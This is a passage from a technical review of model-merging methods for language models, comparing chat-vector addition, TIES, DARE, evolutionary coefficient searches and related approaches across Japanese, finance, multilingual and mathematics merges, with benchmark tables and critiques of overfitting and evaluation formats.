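The densities were much less even, and the Japanese model kept the largest share of its delta. Its developers had started from a version of Mistral continually pretrained on 100 billion tokens of Japanese. Akiba and colleagues suggest that such a large change tolerates random dropping poorly, so the search dropped less of it. The search had no information about the size of any delta, so this result supports the noise argument in the previous section. The scoring rule could also explain it. Any answer in English scored zero, so damage to the model's Japanese would have lowered the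 score especially sharply.

Akiba and colleagues found that giving groups of layers their own coefficients and densities brought no notable improvement, which they attributed to the limited data. They also added models unrelated to Japanese or mathematics, such as a Spanish one and a biomedical one. In this slightly modified search, accuracy fell from 50.0 with no extra models to 48.4 with four and 40.8 with eight. An ideal search would have lost almost no accuracy, because it could have given the irrelevant models coefficients near zero. The drop suggests that the search works less well with 22 settings to choose than with six.

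The method also worked for merging two Llama 2 models with 13 billion parameters each. The merge found by the search scored 31.2 on Japanese MGSM, compared with 13.2 for the better of the two source models.

Akiba and colleagues also searched for layer paths, in which text passes through a chosen sequence of layers from two models and the weights stay unchanged. A path through Shisa Gamma and the merge found by their search raised the Japanese MGSM score to 55.2, but it enlarged the model to 10 billion parameters and lowered the general Japanese average to 66.2.

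### A separate coefficient for the chat vector

Shisa Gamma had been through both continual pretraining and instruction tuning, so a single coefficient controlled the two together. OptiMer, which Song and Utiyama published in March 2026, separates them. They continually pretrained a separate copy of the Gemma 3 27B base model on each of several datasets, including Japanese, Chinese, mathematics and code, with a billion tokens in each. They then added the resulting deltas, which contained no chat training, and the chat vector to the base model, each with its own coefficient.

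They merged with DARE-Linear and ran 100 trials of TPE. The chat coefficient could range from 0.3 to 1 and the others from 0 to 1. For a merge of Japanese and mathematics, they tested each trial's model on 100 problems from GSM8K and 100 from Japanese MGSM, then retested the three best on up to 300 problems from each benchmark.

The usual alternative is to train one model on a mixture of all the datasets, which requires choosing the proportions before training. The table compares both approaches for Japanese and mathematics. The average covers nine scores for English, mathematics, code, Japanese and Chinese.

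| Model | Average | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIES, equal coefficients | 52.66 | 69.52 | 26.22 | 0.00 | 30.11 |
| DARE-TIES, equal coefficients | 59.80 | 73.77 | 60.98 | 0.80 | 39.53 |
| Task arithmetic, equal coefficients | 60.59 | 74.45 | 60.37 | 1.60 | 41.49 |
| DARE-Linear, equal coefficients | 67.65 | 78.17 | 58.54 | 65.00 | 42.96 |
| Mixed training data, chat vector at 0.6 | 67.86 | 83.62 | 50.00 | 68.80 | 49.57 |
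| DARE-Linear, searched | 69.98 | 84.46 | 59.76 | 70.40 | 55.20 |
| Japanese delta only, chat vector at 0.6 | 70.19 | 83.78 | 68.29 | 68.20 | 55.32 |

The searched merge beat every other version that used both datasets. It didn't beat the last row, which leaves out the mathematics data altogether.

### What the search itself added

The merges with equal coefficients are weak competition. Three deltas with equal shares would get about a third each, and a third is too little for the chat vector. Song and Utiyama show this themselves in a test where they kept an English delta at full strength and varied only the chat coefficient:

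| Chat coefficient | Average | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 56.12 | 65.20 | 20.73 | 54.00 |
| 0.5 | 64.65 | 77.41 | 64.63 | 64.20 |
| 0.6 | 66.36 | 80.82 | 66.46 | 67.60 |
| 0.8 | 61.31 | 80.82 | 28.05 | 70.00 |
| 0.9 | 58.39 | 80.36 | 8.54 | 68.40 |
| 1.0 | 39.17 | 14.86 | 1.83 | 37.20 |

The 0.6 in the last row of the earlier table came from this sweep of eleven values. Although this value was tuned on English, the Japanese delta did slightly better with it than the merge of Japanese and mathematics did after a 100-trial search. The searched merge of Japanese and code averaged 69.68. Of the three searched merges, only the one of Japanese, Chinese and mathematics beat the Japanese delta alone, averaging 70.37 and winning by less than 0.2 points.

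The ranking of the equal-coefficient merges also depends heavily on one test, MBPP. Task arithmetic trails DARE-Linear by 7 points on average, almost entirely because it scored 1.60 on MBPP while DARE-Linear scored 65.00. Song and Utiyama examined the failed answers and found malformed code, with errors such as missing indentation.

The best trials for Japanese and mathematics had a large chat coefficient and small coefficients for the other two deltas. The chat vector was almost orthogonal to each continual-pretraining delta (cosine 0.03), and the cosines among those deltas were 0.29 to 0.31. Song and Utiyama take these low values as a sign that the deltas can be added with little interference, though even orthogonality doesn't guarantee this.

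A more telling number is the cosine between the searched merges' total change from the base model and the chat vector, which was above 0.97. The part of the change at right angles to the chat vector was therefore at most

√(1 − 0.97²) / 0.97 ≈ 0.25

times as long as the part along it. The searched models are mostly the chat model at reduced strength, with a modest amount of continual pretraining mixed in. The small size of those additions may explain the lack of interference better than their angle does. It also makes this an easier case than the Sailor merge, where the language delta was probably the larger one.

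### The chosen coefficients and the narrow optimum

The coefficients set how much of each dataset's delta to use, so Song and Utiyama suggest treating them as proportions for a training mixture. When they retrained on mixtures with those proportions, the averages for the three combinations were 0.8, 0.2 and 5.0 points better than with equal proportions.

Individual coefficients are harder to interpret. These are the values from searches that aimed only at Japanese:

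| Allowed range | Chat | Japanese | Chinese | English | Mathematics | Code | Japanese score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.569 | 0.055 | 0.006 | 0.129 | 0.489 | 0.033 | 73.37 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.653 | 0.166 | 0.062 | 0.038 | −0.060 | 0.376 | 73.85 |

The first search gave the mathematics delta a coefficient almost nine times that of the Japanese delta. When negative coefficients were allowed, the search dropped the mathematics delta and used the code delta instead. The score hardly changed, so very different recipes can evidently do about equally well.

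Song and Utiyama found high scores only in a small region of the search space and conclude that a grid search would be impractical. In a longer search of 500 trials on a related model, scores were mediocre below the best chat coefficient and collapsed above it. The optimum seems to be narrow mainly in that one coefficient, though, which a builder can tune with a short sweep.

Part of the collapse may come from the tests. Google's own Gemma 3 27B chat model scored 15.39 on GSM8K and 2.44 on HumanEval in this study, which looks far too low for a chat model of that size. In the sweep, GSM8K fell from 80.36 to 14.86 as the chat coefficient rose from 0.9 to 1.0. Such a small increase seems very unlikely to destroy the model's ability to do grade-school arithmetic.

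Song and Utiyama gave every model one worked example before each question, and warn that their scores may differ from those on public leaderboards. On HumanEval, the chat model often repeated the task description or returned nothing. If the test format penalises a chat model's usual way of answering, a search will produce a lower chat-vector coefficient for that reason alone. A higher coefficient may work better for someone using the merged model as a chatbot.

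The saving in compute is more convincing. The 100 trials took 8.6 hours on eight GPUs, while a single training run on mixed data took 128.9 hours. Song and Utiyama report a saving of 15 to 35 times, depending on the number of datasets. They leave out the training of the separate deltas because it takes as much compute as training on the mixture. They didn't compare OptiMer with methods that estimate good proportions from much smaller models, which would also avoid repeated full-size runs.

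### Narrow objectives

A builder can reuse the same deltas for a new purpose by running the search again with a different score. Song and Utiyama did this for four objectives:

| Objective | Average | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 65.35 | 82.49 | 44.51 | 71.40 | 69.56 | 62.93 |
| Mathematics | 58.37 | 82.87 | 4.88 | 72.60 | 68.47 | 58.99 |
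| Japanese | 69.07 | 84.69 | 68.29 | 69.20 | 73.37 | 62.85 |
| Chinese | 44.29 | 72.71 | 11.59 | 1.60 | 40.78 | 63.60 |

Optimising for mathematics cut the HumanEval score to 4.88, and the merge optimised for Japanese had the best mathematics score. Compared with that Japanese merge, the merge optimised for Chinese scored less than a point higher on Chinese, but it scored more than 30 points lower on Japanese and lost nearly all of the MBPP score.

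The mathematics search chose a chat coefficient of 0.933. In the sweep above, a coefficient of 0.9 also produced a very low HumanEval score but good scores on GSM8K and MBPP. A model that passes 72.60% of MBPP can clearly program, so the HumanEval result probably reflects the form of its answers. The model is still useless to someone who needs code in the form HumanEval requires, and nothing in the search would have revealed this.

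The same can happen to any behaviour the score doesn't measure. For the merge of Japanese and mathematics, the score covered only two sets of mathematics problems. On TruthfulQA, the searched merge scored 55.20, below the stock chat model's 64.87 but above the equal-coefficient merges, which scored between 30 and 43. The search didn't select for truthfulness, so its advantage over the equal-coefficient merges was accidental. Refusal of harmful requests is equally unprotected, which is why some methods in a later section put safety data in the objective.

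One remedy is to optimize several goals at once without adding them into a single score. NSGA-II, a widely used algorithm of this kind, keeps every candidate that no other candidate matches or beats on all goals. The builder can then see how much a gain on one goal reduces performance on the others and choose among the remaining candidates.

*MERGE³* (Mencattini, Minut et al., 2025) used NSGA-II to merge Italian, German and Dutch models with the original Mistral 7B, with accuracy in each language as a separate goal. On translated versions of ARC, a set of school science questions, the merged model outscored each language's own model: 69% against 61% in Italian, 72% against 61% in German and 69% against 50% in Dutch. It also scored 79% in English, against Mistral's 75%.

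### Cheaper searches

That merge ran on a single consumer graphics card, which MERGE³ was designed to make possible. Mencattini and colleagues estimate that the search by Akiba and colleagues would take more than a month on one RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card. Scoring a thousand merged models on 1,069 problems each requires over a million answers. MERGE³ reduces the computation needed for scoring about 50-fold by testing each candidate on only 20 to 100 problems and estimating its score on the rest.

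The estimate uses item response theory, which comes from the design of school and university entrance tests. It gives the probability of a correct answer as

1 / (1 + exp(β − α'γ))

Here γ is a list of scores for a model's abilities, α measures how much the question depends on each ability, and β is the question's difficulty. Mencattini and colleagues estimated α and β from the results of many models on a public leaderboard. They then ran each source model once on the full question set to estimate its γ.

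They assume that a merged model's γ is a weighted sum of the source models' abilities, so a few answers are enough to estimate the weights. The formula then predicts the remaining answers. In the basic version, a candidate that has answered 20 of GSM8K's 1,319 questions gets about 98.5% of its score from predictions. A second version gives the actual answers more influence.

The assumption allows for little interference. The weights can represent a merged model that is weaker than its sources overall, but not one that loses a single ability both sources had and keeps the others. Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge that interference could break the assumption, but reply that only merges that improve on their sources matter in a search. Their estimates of the accuracy of six existing merged models were closer to the true values than those of earlier methods.

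They merged mathematics models with Japanese, German, Dutch and Romanian ones, using 25 candidates in each of seven generations. The merged models were 10% to 20% more accurate than either source on translated GSM8K problems. Searching with fewer problems still left the Japanese merge less accurate than the model that Akiba and colleagues had found with the full set.

These experiments used the software *Mergenetic*, which runs on top of mergekit and offers 19 search algorithms. Users can score candidates on a sample of questions and write custom scoring rules, such as requiring an answer to be both correct and in the right language. Minut and colleagues used it to repeat the Japanese mathematics merge, scoring candidates on 100 problems, and again reported a gain of 10% to 20% over the source models.

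Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025) point out in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* that earlier searches fix the groups of weights that share a coefficient, such as whole layers. Their method, M2N2, from Sakana AI, lets the search vary these groups. It keeps a collection of models and repeatedly merges two of them. Each merge picks a random split point in the list of weights and a mixing ratio w, then uses more of one parent before the split and more of the other after it. A merged model that outperforms the worst model in the collection replaces it. Repeated merging gradually divides the weights into finer groups.

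Two further rules keep the collection varied. Models that solve the same question split one point equally, so a model earns the full point if it is the only one to solve it and a twentieth if 20 models do. After choosing a first parent, M2N2 looks for a second that does well on the questions the first gets wrong.

Abrantes and colleagues tested these rules most closely on tiny classifiers of handwritten digits, with 19,210 weights. When they merged a network trained on the digits 0 to 4 with one trained on 5 to 9, the split point was crucial and matching parents helped throughout. They also applied M2N2 to language models. The digit experiments can't show how well M2N2 works with a large language delta, because both networks had learned tasks of the same kind and size.

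### Overfitting to the development set

Choosing the highest-scoring of many trials favours lucky ones. Suppose 100 merges all have a true accuracy of 50%, and each answers 100 questions. The standard error of each score is 5 points, and the best of the 100 scores will on average be about 2.5 standard errors too high, so the winner will score about 62% or 63%. With 1,000 trials on 1,069 problems, the same calculation gives an excess of about 5 points. The excess is usually smaller in practice because real merges with similar settings tend to get the same questions right, but a builder still needs questions not used in the search to measure the winner's accuracy.

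Akiba and colleagues didn't use the 250 problems in MGSM in their search, so those problems could serve as a separate test. The separation is less clear for OptiMer. Song and Utiyama took their development questions from benchmarks on which they also report results, and they don't mention excluding those questions from the final scores. Japanese MGSM has only 250 problems, so their second round, which used up to 300 questions per test, probably included all of them.

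In *EvoGM*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report development and test scores side by side. They merged ten versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B, each fine-tuned on different instruction data, and ran a separate search for each of eight tests. Their method trains a small neural network on past trials to turn poor coefficients into better ones. After each round, the best merges become the source models for the next.

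Each cell below shows the score on the development questions, then the score on the test questions. NLGraph contains reasoning problems about networks of points and links, and MMLU-Pro contains difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects.

| Test | Base model | Task arithmetic, no search | CMA-ES | EvoGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLGraph | 28.5 / 28.4 | 28.0 / 28.6 | 43.0 / 44.5 | 54.5 / 53.7 |
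| GSM8K | 25.5 / 15.5 | 35.0 / 26.0 | 43.0 / 34.3 | 49.5 / 43.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.0 / 42.5 | 46.5 / 38.9 | 53.0 / 42.8 | 54.0 / 44.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 27.1 / 20.7 | 28.6 / 23.4 | 38.6 / 21.7 | 42.9 / 22.4 |

On NLGraph, the gains from searching were real, since almost all of them carried over to the test questions. Most of the gain on GSM8K carried over too. Every model in the table, including the base model, did worse on the GSM8K test questions than on the development questions, so the development questions must have been easier.

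The search clearly overfit on MMLU-Pro. EvoGM was 14 points ahead of plain task arithmetic on the development questions but a point behind on the test. The development scores for MMLU-Pro are all multiples of 1/70, which suggests that the search used only 70 questions. On TruthfulQA, the searched merges led the base model by 7 or 8 points in development but by less than 2 points on the test.

Each of these searches optimised for a single test. When Jiang and colleagues searched for one set of coefficients for all eight tests, which is what a general chat model would need, little of the advantage remained. Their published overall average combines development and test scores, but on the test questions alone, EvoGM averages 35.5%, CMA-ES 34.9% and task arithmetic without search 34.7%.

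## Which methods work for language and domain merges

Plain sums and averages of language or domain deltas usually do about as well as TIES and DARE if the coefficients are well chosen. TIES and DARE-TIES have had their clearest success with small add-on models trained well past the usual stopping point. The strength of the chat vector and how far training has moved the weights seem to matter more than the choice of method.

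### Merges in finance

Hirano and Imajo (2024), in *The Construction of Instruction-tuned LLMs for Finance without Instruction Data*, made a Japanese finance chat model without any finance conversations. They started from Nekomata 14B, a Japanese version of Qwen with a public instruction-tuned counterpart. They continually pretrained the base model on 370 million tokens of financial text, such as central bank speeches and company reports, then added the chat vector. They gave both deltas a coefficient of 1 and did no tuning.

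On five tests of financial knowledge, the merged model averaged 49.4%, compared with 47.2% for the finance model without the chat vector and 49.1% for the ordinary instruction-tuned model. The 0.3-point lead over the instruction-tuned model is too small to be meaningful, because the standard errors on most of the individual tests were between 2 and 8 points.

Hirano and Imajo also had GPT-4o grade answers to 360 finance questions on a scale from 0 to 10. The merged model scored 2.58, the original base model 1.11 and the instruction-tuned model 0.03. An instruction-tuned model shouldn't be worse at answering questions than its own base, and this one returned nothing for one sample question, so the prompt format may have been wrong for it. The merged model can evidently answer questions, but this test can't show whether it beats a working chat model.

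Hirano and Imajo say the merge worked because the two deltas were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine of about 0.002. The small size of the finance delta could explain the result equally well. Their peak learning rate was 0.0000005, a twentieth of the rate in the Basque and Catalan experiments below.

*Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs* (Ueda, Portet and colleagues, 2025) compared merging methods on larger deltas. It used three public models that other groups had continually pretrained from Llama 3 8B, one each for finance, mathematics and Japanese, and no chat vector. It tested every merge on 18 financial tasks, including sentiment analysis, Japanese text classification and calculations from company accounts.

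They merged in three stages. First they merged each model with the base, which for task arithmetic just means using its delta at less than full strength. Next they merged the two best results, and finally they added the third model. At each stage they tried nine settings and kept the best:

| Merge | Task arithmetic | TIES | DARE-TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base + finance | 36.50 | 35.72 | 34.49 |
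| Base + mathematics | 27.43 | 26.49 | 25.15 |
| Base + Japanese | 26.00 | 26.16 | 25.61 |
| Best two | 38.92 | 38.39 | 33.78 |
| All three | 37.82 | 31.56 | 24.86 |

Before merging, the base model scored 24.88, the finance model 35.89, the mathematics model 23.85 and the Japanese model 25.29. The finance and mathematics models therefore combined well under both task arithmetic and TIES. The DARE-TIES score in the fourth row isn't directly comparable because it is for finance and Japanese, the two models that had done best with that method.

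Adding the third model cost task arithmetic about one point and TIES almost seven. DARE-TIES fell back to the level of the base model. However, Ueda and colleagues tuned the coefficient only for task arithmetic. For TIES and DARE-TIES they tuned the density and left the coefficients alone. A remark that task arithmetic worked best with 10% to 30% of the second model suggests that its coefficient divided the weight between the two models. If so, the chosen values of 0.7, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8 give

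finance + mathematics = base + 0.56 × finance delta + 0.12 × mathematics delta

and the last stage, which also used 0.8, gives

all three = base + 0.45 × finance delta + 0.10 × mathematics delta + 0.16 × Japanese delta

So the task-arithmetic merge was mostly the finance model, which suited a finance benchmark. TIES could not give extra weight to the finance delta in this way. Its collapse in the last stage may be due as much to the fixed coefficients as to the sign election.

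The DARE-TIES results fit the earlier argument about noise. The highest density tried was 0.9, and the best was 0.8 or 0.9 in every merge, so the best merges dropped only 10% to 20% of the parameters in these large deltas.

Ueda and colleagues also looked at individual answers. In one case, the finance and mathematics merge correctly combined two figures from a table, which neither source model had done. Another question gave a hypothetical revenue for 2019 and asked for the percentage change since 2018. The mathematics model correctly answered 79.5%, but the merged model needlessly rescaled the 2018 figure as well and answered 0.81%. An average score can hide losses like this. The researchers also tested only financial tasks, and they chose the settings and reported the results on the same benchmark.

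### Adding a language to an instruction-tuned model

*Merge and Conquer* is closer to the usual chat-vector merge. It continually pretrains the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B on about 3.5 billion tokens each of Basque, Galician, Catalan and Spanish, with a little English to limit forgetting. It then merges each resulting model with the matching instruction-tuned model.

They compared averaging, task arithmetic, DARE with TIES, and Breadcrumbs with TIES. The table shows scores averaged over the four languages, with each merged model tested in its own language. "Knowledge" covers multiple-choice tests, including reading comprehension. Translation is scored in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. The last column shows IFEval scores in the four languages.

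| Model and method | Knowledge | Translation | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 59.80 | 21.97 | 53.69 |
| + language, averaging | 63.79 | 24.64 | 46.22 |
| + language, task arithmetic | 63.59 | 24.61 | 45.62 |
| + language, DARE | 63.19 | 24.07 | 37.94 |
| + language, Breadcrumbs | 63.55 | 9.11 | 39.09 |
| Qwen3 8B, instruction-tuned | 56.00 | 19.68 | 71.32 |
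| + language, averaging | 60.80 | 22.98 | 58.18 |
| + language, task arithmetic | 58.66 | 24.38 | 72.72 |
| + language, DARE | 56.43 | 24.11 | 73.64 |
| + language, Breadcrumbs | 60.62 | 6.78 | 36.92 |

In the study's main results, which use averaging, merging improves language skills but weakens instruction following. For Qwen3 8B, the weakening depends on the method. Averaging lowered the instruction-following score by 13 points, while the models merged with task arithmetic and DARE scored slightly higher than the original instruction-tuned model.

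The likely reason is that averaging weakens the chat vector. The stated weight for the language model under averaging is 1, which presumably means equal shares, since weights in an average must add up to 1. Equal shares would halve the chat vector, while a plain sum can keep it at full strength. But this can't be the whole explanation, because task arithmetic and averaging did equally badly overall on Llama.

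The Llama averages also hide large differences between languages. Task arithmetic raised the Basque instruction score from 40.22 to 50.73 but cut the Galician score from 58.66 to 35.04. DARE scored almost the same as task arithmetic in the first three languages, so it would have looked like a good choice to a builder who tested only in Basque. In Spanish, however, DARE scored 23.56 and task arithmetic scored 54.59.

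Breadcrumbs merges failed differently, doing well on multiple-choice questions but producing almost worthless translations into Galician and Catalan, with BLEU scores below 1 on Llama. Testing a merge only on multiple-choice questions can therefore miss a failure to generate usable text.

On Basque, merging performed about as well as joint training. An earlier Llama 3.1 8B model trained on Basque text and English instructions together scored 61.75 on knowledge and 46.82 on instruction following, compared with 61.48 and 50.73 for the task-arithmetic merge. The jointly trained model translated slightly better, at 15.03 against 13.62. Merging has a practical advantage because a builder can reuse the language delta when a developer releases a better chat model from the same base.

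On Llama, instruction following generally got worse as the coefficient gave the language model more weight. Values from 0.5 to 1 worked reasonably well, and task arithmetic collapsed at about 1.5. IFEval mostly checks formal requirements, such as including a keyword or avoiding commas. Its questions about which language to answer in were left out, so the scores give little evidence about the problem Huang and colleagues found, where a merged model followed instructions but answered in English.

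### ElChat, which adapts the chat model directly

Yamaguchi and colleagues propose ElChat as an alternative to adding a chat vector. It needs no base model, and it has three steps:

1. Expand the chat model's vocabulary and continue pretraining it on ordinary text in the new language.
2. Merge the result with the original chat model, to restore chat behaviour that the training damaged.
3. Copy the special-token weights back from the original chat model, as described earlier.

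They merged the two models with spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between them instead of a straight line, but found that ordinary averaging gave similar results. With averaging and a mixing share α, the merged layers are

(1 − α) × chat weights + α × adapted chat weights = chat weights + α × (adapted chat weights − chat weights)

The chat weights are the base plus the chat vector, so ElChat amounts to

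base + chat vector + α × language change

ElChat can be seen as close to an ordinary chat-vector merge. It learns the language change by starting from the chat model instead of the base model, then scales that change down while keeping the chat vector at full strength.

Yamaguchi and colleagues compared the two methods in seven languages: Amharic, Bengali, Burmese, Gujarati, Sinhala, Tamil and Telugu. They used up to 250,000 documents per language and trained only the embedding and output layers and the two layers at either end of the network. The results are averages for Llama 3.1 8B. MGSM covers Bengali and Telugu, and the other tests are in English. MT-Bench grades open-ended conversations, here on a five-point scale.

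| Method | IFEval | GSM8K | MGSM | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat vector | 38% | 33% | 27% | 3.04 |
| ElChat | 47% | 58% | 46% | 2.92 |
| ElChat without the merge | 34% | 40% | 37% | 2.53 |
| ElChat without the copied tokens | 39% | 37% | 32% | 2.65 |

ElChat did much better than the chat vector on three of the four tests, but most of that lead disappears in the last row. The chat-vector models followed the original method, which doesn't copy special-token weights. A builder could easily add that step to a chat-vector merge, so the lead may come more from the special tokens than from where the language training started.

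The results on Qwen2.5 7B were closer. In Bengali, the chat vector solved 60% of the MGSM problems and ElChat 46%, while in Telugu the chat vector solved 27% and ElChat 35%. Overall, each method won half the comparisons on tests of the new languages. But the chat vector was less reliable. With Llama, it did worse on multiple-choice tests than the original chat model, which had no extra language training.

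ElChat lowered Llama's English scores by 7 points on a broad knowledge test and 12 on a set of hard reasoning tasks. A builder must also repeat the language training for every new chat model, because that training starts from a particular chat model. ElChat is most useful when a developer has released only the chat version of a model.

### Whether TIES and DARE beat a tuned plain sum

A comparison between methods can turn on how carefully the researchers tuned each one. *Fine, I'll Merge It Myself* gives a good illustration. *Fine, I'll Merge It Myself* (2025) merged a mathematics model and a code model with TIES at several settings, and measured accuracy on GSM8K:

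| Density | Coefficient 0.5 | Coefficient 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52.08 | 64.52 |
| 0.7 | 46.78 | 61.94 |
| 0.9 | 34.87 | 49.05 |

The best and worst settings differ by 30 points, far more than the usual gap between TIES and task arithmetic. The choice of settings alone could make TIES look excellent or poor here.

*Activation-Informed Merging of Large Language Models* (2025) deliberately kept existing methods at their recommended or default settings, arguing that searching for better ones would overfit the benchmarks. The worry is reasonable, but a comparison without tuning mostly ranks the default settings, and tuning on questions not used in the evaluation would address the overfitting.

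Untuned TIES sometimes fails to produce usable output. *Towards Efficient Reasoning in LLM-Based Recommender Systems via Model Merging* (2026) reports only DARE-TIES because TIES alone consistently failed this way in early trials. The researchers suspect that sign conflicts were the cause.

The largest of these comparisons, *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, did tune its settings. It took four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, merged random combinations of 12 public fine-tuned versions of each, and tested the results on 16 benchmarks. Of the six methods tested, only task arithmetic reliably produced worthwhile gains. With all 12 versions merged, task arithmetic improved average accuracy by 1.02 points over the starting model, while TIES improved it by 0.13.

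"Task arithmetic" in this study means averaging the deltas, because the researchers left mergekit's normalisation on. With 12 deltas, each gets a coefficient of one twelfth. With normalisation off, accuracy fell quickly as the overall coefficient rose. The starting models had already been through post-training, so the merge did not scale down their chat training. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and the researchers used no chat templates, so the results are limited evidence of how well the merged models handle conversation.

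For language and domain merges, there is no good evidence that TIES or DARE generally beats a well-tuned plain sum. DARE's strongest result was on Qwen3 8B, where it beat task arithmetic by 0.9 points on instruction following but trailed it by 2.2 on knowledge. The best results for TIES in earlier sections came from comparisons with untuned addition or a weighted average. In Song and Utiyama's experiments, a short sweep of the chat coefficient matched a much longer search over several settings.

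### The number of deltas

Song and Zheng describe how to measure the effect of another delta by testing a merged model on one task before and after adding it, then subtracting the first score from the second. A negative result indicates destructive interference.

By this measure, adding more languages hurt Basque performance in *Merge and Conquer*. Averaging Llama's instruction-tuned model with the Basque model gave a knowledge score of 58.36. Including all four language models gave 51.66, only slightly above the 49.29 of the instruction-tuned model alone.

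But the smaller Basque gain may come from dilution rather than interference. The stated weight for each language model fell from 1 to 0.25. If the instruction-tuned model kept half the average, each language's share fell from a half to an eighth. The Basque gain also fell to about a quarter of its earlier size, from 9.1 to 2.4 points, so dilution alone would explain the drop. Separating the two causes would require an experiment that adds languages while holding the Basque coefficient fixed.

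More deltas can also help, if the aim is to improve a model generally and not to preserve each specialist's skill. The table shows the averages from the 16-benchmark study, with changes in points relative to the starting model:

| Versions merged | Task arithmetic: merges that improved | Average change | TIES: merges that improved | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | −0.02 | 78% | +0.11 |
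| 4 | 88% | +0.50 | 85% | +0.14 |
| 6 | 100% | +0.74 | 87% | +0.18 |
| 12 | 100% | +1.02 | 75% | +0.13 |

TIES improved the model more often than task arithmetic when merging two deltas, the number in the simplest chat and language merge. Task arithmetic overtook TIES as the number of deltas grew, probably because averaging cancels changes specific to one version of the model and keeps those that several share. All the gains were small, and most individual versions were worse than the model they came from.

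The same researchers also merged three mathematics and three medical versions of each Qwen3 model. The six-way merges did almost as well in each field as merges of only that field's three models, at least with task arithmetic and TIES. They conclude that clearly separate specialisms interfere little with each other. This is encouraging for domain merges, but all the models were fine-tuned, and fine-tuning usually produces much smaller deltas than continual pretraining.

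### Model size and length of training

Larger models may tolerate merging better. In *Merge and Conquer*, averaging lowered instruction following by 13.1 points for Qwen3 8B and 9.3 points for Qwen3 14B, while the knowledge gains were similar, at 4.8 and 5.5 points. Two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend, but the result agrees with Yadav, Vu and colleagues, who found that the choice of method hardly mattered at 64 billion parameters.

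Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), from Amazon, asked in *Are we Merging the Right Models?* how long builders should train specialists before merging them. Builders usually stop when the error on held-out examples is lowest, because after that the model starts to overfit, or memorise its training data. The team saved specialists at points from a quarter of that training time to five times as long.

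The study trained five low-rank adapters for each of three sizes of Qwen 3.5 (0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters). The adapters covered mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual ability and safety, with 10,000 training examples each. The study then merged all five using several methods.

Simple averaging worked best with specialists trained for a quarter to three quarters of the usual time. By five times the usual time, it had lost 14 to 23 points. TIES improved with overfitted specialists and peaked at 1.5 to 5 times the usual time, scoring 2.5 to 8.7 points higher than at the usual stopping point. DARE-TIES changed less but also did slightly better with longer training. Task arithmetic, with the best of three coefficients, fell in between. TIES and DARE-TIES with long-trained specialists gave the best merged models at all three sizes.

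Kozodoi and colleagues explain this by splitting the error into parts. For an average of N models with equal variances, the standard formula is

expected error = bias² + variance / N + (1 − 1/N) × covariance

Bias is the models' average error, variance is how much each model deviates from that average, and covariance is how much the models deviate together. Longer training lowers bias but raises variance and covariance.

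Training models long enough to overfit could make a simple average worse but a TIES merge better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the longer training cuts bias² from 0.30 to 0.20 but raises variance from 0.10 to 0.30 and covariance from 0.02 to 0.15. The error of a simple average of five models would then rise from 0.336 to 0.38. If TIES's trimming and sign election removed three quarters of the covariance, the error would instead fall from 0.324 to 0.29.

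Kozodoi and colleagues compare this to a random forest, which averages many overfitted decision trees. The comparison is loose because the trees in a forest all learn the same task, while these specialists learned different ones. They call their explanation a hypothesis. They ran DARE with only one set of random draws and kept the learning rate constant, which may have exaggerated the overfitting. They also note that Horoi and colleagues found the opposite in image models and T5, where overtrained specialists merged worse with TIES and DARE.

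The advice may not extend to language deltas. Low-rank adapters can move a model only in a limited set of directions, which probably keeps even overfitted specialists close together. Continual pretraining isn't restricted this way, and more of it makes the delta larger. In the Bengali experiment by Tao and colleagues, extra pretraining eventually stopped improving the TIES merges.

### Distance from the base

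Ueda and colleagues measured how far their models had moved by computing the cosine between the full weights of each model and its base. It was 0.979 for the mathematics model and 0.987 for the Japanese one, compared with 0.997 to 0.999 for three ordinary fine-tuned models. Because the cosine compares full weights rather than deltas, even a value of 0.98 means a large change.

Merges of closer models tended to score better relative to the average of their two source models. But closeness did not predict whether a merge would beat the better source model, except that very distant pairs often did much worse than it. A builder could therefore treat a large distance as a warning, but could not use distance to pick the best merge.

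How far the merged model ends up from the starting model also matters. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, merges by task arithmetic and TIES generally stayed within 50 units of the starting model. Merges by Iso-C, which gives every main direction of the combined delta equal strength, often ended up 100 to 300 units away or more. Iso-C lowered accuracy by 5.4 points on average when 12 versions were merged.

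### Results by study

The table includes two studies from earlier sections. Margins are in points and compare methods within a study, except where stated.

| Study | Deltas | Best method | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirano and Imajo | Chat, finance | Plain sum, the only method tried | 0.3 over the instruction-tuned model on knowledge |
| Ueda and colleagues | Finance, mathematics | Task arithmetic | 0.5 over TIES |
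| Ueda and colleagues | Finance, mathematics, Japanese | Task arithmetic | 6.3 over TIES, 13.0 over DARE-TIES |
| *Merge and Conquer*, Llama 3.1 8B | Chat, one language | Averaging | 0.2 over task arithmetic on knowledge, 0.6 on instructions |
| *Merge and Conquer*, Qwen3 8B | Chat, one language | Averaging for knowledge, DARE for instructions | 2.1 and 0.9 over task arithmetic |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Chat, one language | ElChat | 9 over the chat vector on IFEval, 19 on MGSM |
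| *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* | 12 mixed fine-tunes | Task arithmetic, normalised | 0.9 over TIES |
| Kozodoi and colleagues | Five low-rank specialists | TIES or DARE-TIES, after long training | 2.5 to 8.7 for TIES over its score at the usual stopping point |
| Tao and colleagues | English instructions, one language | TIES | 3.4 over a weighted average |
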